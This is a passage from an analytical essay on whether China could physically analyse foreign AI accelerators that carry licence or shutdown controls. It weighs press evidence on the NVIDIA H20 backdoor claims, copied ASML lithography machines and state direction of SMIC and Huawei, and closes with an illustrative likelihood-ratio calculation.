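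The accusations became more specific in August, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, claimed that the H20 might contain a hardware backdoor for remote shutdown. Chinese authorities had also sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that China was also requiring a security review of NVIDIA's processors.

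A security review can be done without examining chips under a microscope. The best precedent is China's review of the American memory maker Micron, which began on 31 March 2023 and ended on 21 May, when China ruled that Micron had failed. Seven weeks is long enough to question a company and read its documents, but a short time for reverse-engineering an unfamiliar circuit.

China does not appear to have published a physical analysis of the H20, or any findings from an inspection in 2026. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, was sceptical of the original backdoor claim because it lacked detail, according to a reader's comment under *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Another reader commented that anyone who took the story seriously would already be grinding and etching sample chips layer by layer and comparing them with known good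 ones.

That comparison would help only if the "good" chips had no backdoor. The H20 is closely related to the H100, and a function that NVIDIA had put into both would not show up as a difference. Time was less of an obstacle, since ten microscopes working at the speed assumed earlier could photograph a large accelerator die in about a month, and 16 months have passed since the summons.

China's silence is nevertheless weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Its analysts may have looked and found nothing, consistent with NVIDIA's denial, and publishing that result would have undermined the case against the chip. Or they may have found something useful and kept it secret. Officials may also have thought laboratory analysis unnecessary, because a shutdown command has to reach the chip, and monitoring a server's network traffic is much easier than mapping billions of transistors. Ten days before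 the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about backdoors in foreign chips and recommended using domestic chips, updating software, checking device logs and monitoring for abnormal traffic.

### Copied chipmaking machines

Press reports contain much more evidence of Chinese engineers taking chipmaking machines apart. The most detailed account is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in a secret Shenzhen laboratory. The machine, finished in early 2025, produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

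About 100 recent graduates were taking apart components from ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and from the older type of machine that SMIC uses. A camera recorded the disassembly at each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembled a component received a bonus.

The account relies mainly on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. Some public documents are consistent with it. Reuters found eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources that a former ASML specialist's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had filed in 18 months. In July 2026, Reuters still described the prototype as years from production, but it cited its own earlier report, so this was not independent confirmation. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that a complete extreme ultraviolet machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography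 and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has published evidence for it.

One story from October 2025 deserves little weight. Asia Times reported a claim that a Chinese company had broken one of its older ASML machines by taking it apart and had then called ASML for help. The claim came from a post on X by Brandon Weichert, an editor at a US magazine, and Wccftech noted that ASML had not verified it.

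China has made more progress with an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet machines. In July 2026, Sterling reported in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was leading an effort to mass-produce them. But Gilli and colleagues counted only five machines due for delivery in 2026 and considered them still under development.

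Copying a machine is weak evidence of an ability to analyse a chip because the work is so different. A graduate at a desk can unscrew a part, measure it, put it back and see whether it works. An analyst destroys a chip's layers by stripping them off, and needs an electron microscope to see anything useful. The desk cameras in Shenzhen would not help an analyst trace a wire 20 nm wide.

Copying a lithography machine also differs from analysing a chip in that the copy has to work. Gilli and colleagues say an extreme ultraviolet machine has roughly 700,000 parts from about 5,000 suppliers. They argue that the hardest task is keeping these parts working together within tiny tolerances, which engineers learn to do through years of testing and failure. An analyst who wants to know how an accelerator checks a licence doesn't have to manufacture the accelerator. So if China fails to copy ASML's machines,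 that won't be good evidence that it can't analyse foreign chips.

The Shenzhen project suggests how China might approach a governed accelerator. According to Reuters' sources, reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Similarly, a former NVIDIA engineer who knew where the licence check was could save analysts a lot of searching. The project is also evidence that the state is prepared to fund years of secret reverse engineering. That makes an attempt on an accelerator more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the attempt would succeed.

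### Skill at the state's disposal

Most of the evidence so far is about the abilities of two companies, SMIC and Huawei, but premise 4 is about what China could do. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In practice, the state's access to SMIC's analysts would depend on how readily it makes companies share what they know.

The best example is SMIC's licensing of its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, which Ahmad and Wagner say was the government's decision, not SMIC's. They give no source, so the claim depends on how reliable their contacts are. If they are right, the government has made SMIC give its most valuable manufacturing knowledge to a domestic competitor. Lending a few analysts for a single project would be a much smaller sacrifice for SMIC.

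The licence is evidence of the government's authority over SMIC, but only indirect evidence of skill. SMIC can write down process recipes for Hua Hong, but the state would need SMIC's people, or others with similar experience, to examine a foreign chip.

Huawei's ties to the state are closer. Reuters' sources describe the lithography project as a government programme in which Huawei coordinates companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei has also sent staff to factories and research centres across the country. One of its partners, an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun, reportedly integrated the extreme ultraviolet light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the prototype to start running in early 2025. Ahmad and Wagner also mention a prototype design tool that Peking University researchers developed for Huawei's stacked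 chips.

These channels connect Huawei with state laboratories, but the reported work concerns optics and design software. No public account describes Huawei's failure analysts examining foreign chips for the government. Huawei reportedly keeps its semiconductor teams isolated from one another, so the analysts' skills may not spread easily on their own, but an official who knew which team to ask could get its help.

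The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report from November about a working group under Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. The group reportedly helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, and gathers intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. US officials separately allege that a Chinese businesswoman worked with Chinese intelligence to spy on Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder. China calls the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

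The working group could make a physical attack easier by supplying a laboratory with smuggled accelerators and stolen design files, even if it employs no failure analysts.

### How much each piece of evidence should count

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds of the claim by simple multiplication:

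odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A 50% belief means odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 9 makes the odds 9 to 1, which is 90%. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 1, or 60%. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

The first claim is that China can analyse its own 7 nm chips, meaning that engineers there can trace a fault to a single transistor. If SMIC would have had a 90% chance of achieving its production record with this skill and a 10% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 9. That seems reasonable if one thinks SMIC could hardly have raised yields on N+2 and moved on to N+3 through luck, hired experience and inspection machines alone.

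The same production record gives much less support to the claim that China can analyse a foreign governed accelerator well enough to read or change its protected functions. If that claim is true, China can almost certainly analyse its own chips, say with 95% probability. But China could easily be able to analyse its own chips even if the claim is false. GlobalFoundries can trace faults to single transistors too, and that doesn't make it able to break into a protected accelerator. Suppose this probability is 60%. The chance of seeing SMIC's production record is then

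0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

if China can analyse a governed accelerator, and

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58

if it can't. The ratio is about 1.5, so a 50% belief rises only to 60%.

Better evidence about yields would hardly change the 60% belief about governed accelerators. Even if the production record proved that SMIC could analyse its own chips, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and the belief would rise to 61%. Someone who thinks hired engineers and inspection explain much of SMIC's progress might put the chance that SMIC would have this record without being able to analyse its own chips at 30% instead of 10%. The ratio for China's own chips would then fall from 9 to 3, but the belief about governed accelerators would drop only to 57%.

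The 60% assumption matters much more. If it were 20%, the ratio for governed accelerators would rise to 3.3 and the belief to 77%. A figure of 20% would be right if laboratories that can analyse their own 7 nm chips could usually break into protected ones too. The missing layout files, locked test modes and alarms are good reasons to think they usually can't.

The other evidence can be given rough ratios in the same way.

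| Evidence | Ratio for "China can analyse its own 7 nm chips" | Ratio for "China can analyse a foreign governed accelerator" |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's production record | 9 | 1.5 |
| State direction of SMIC and Huawei | 1 | 1.2 |
| Copying of lithography machines | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| No published analysis of the H20 | 1 | 0.9 |

State direction gets a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the ability to analyse foreign chips because it would help China bring together company analysts, security specialists and stolen files. It has little bearing on whether SMIC can diagnose its own faults. The missing H20 analysis gets a ratio of 0.9, which assumes an 85% chance that China would have stayed silent if it could do such work and a 95% chance if it could not.

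If the four pieces of evidence were independent, their ratios for a governed accelerator would multiply to about 1.8, which would raise a 50% belief to 64%. Both figures should be a little lower, because the evidence on state direction and on lithography machines comes partly from the same Reuters report. A single publication from a Chinese security laboratory could count for more than all four together if it described reading a key from a modern chip designed to erase it.
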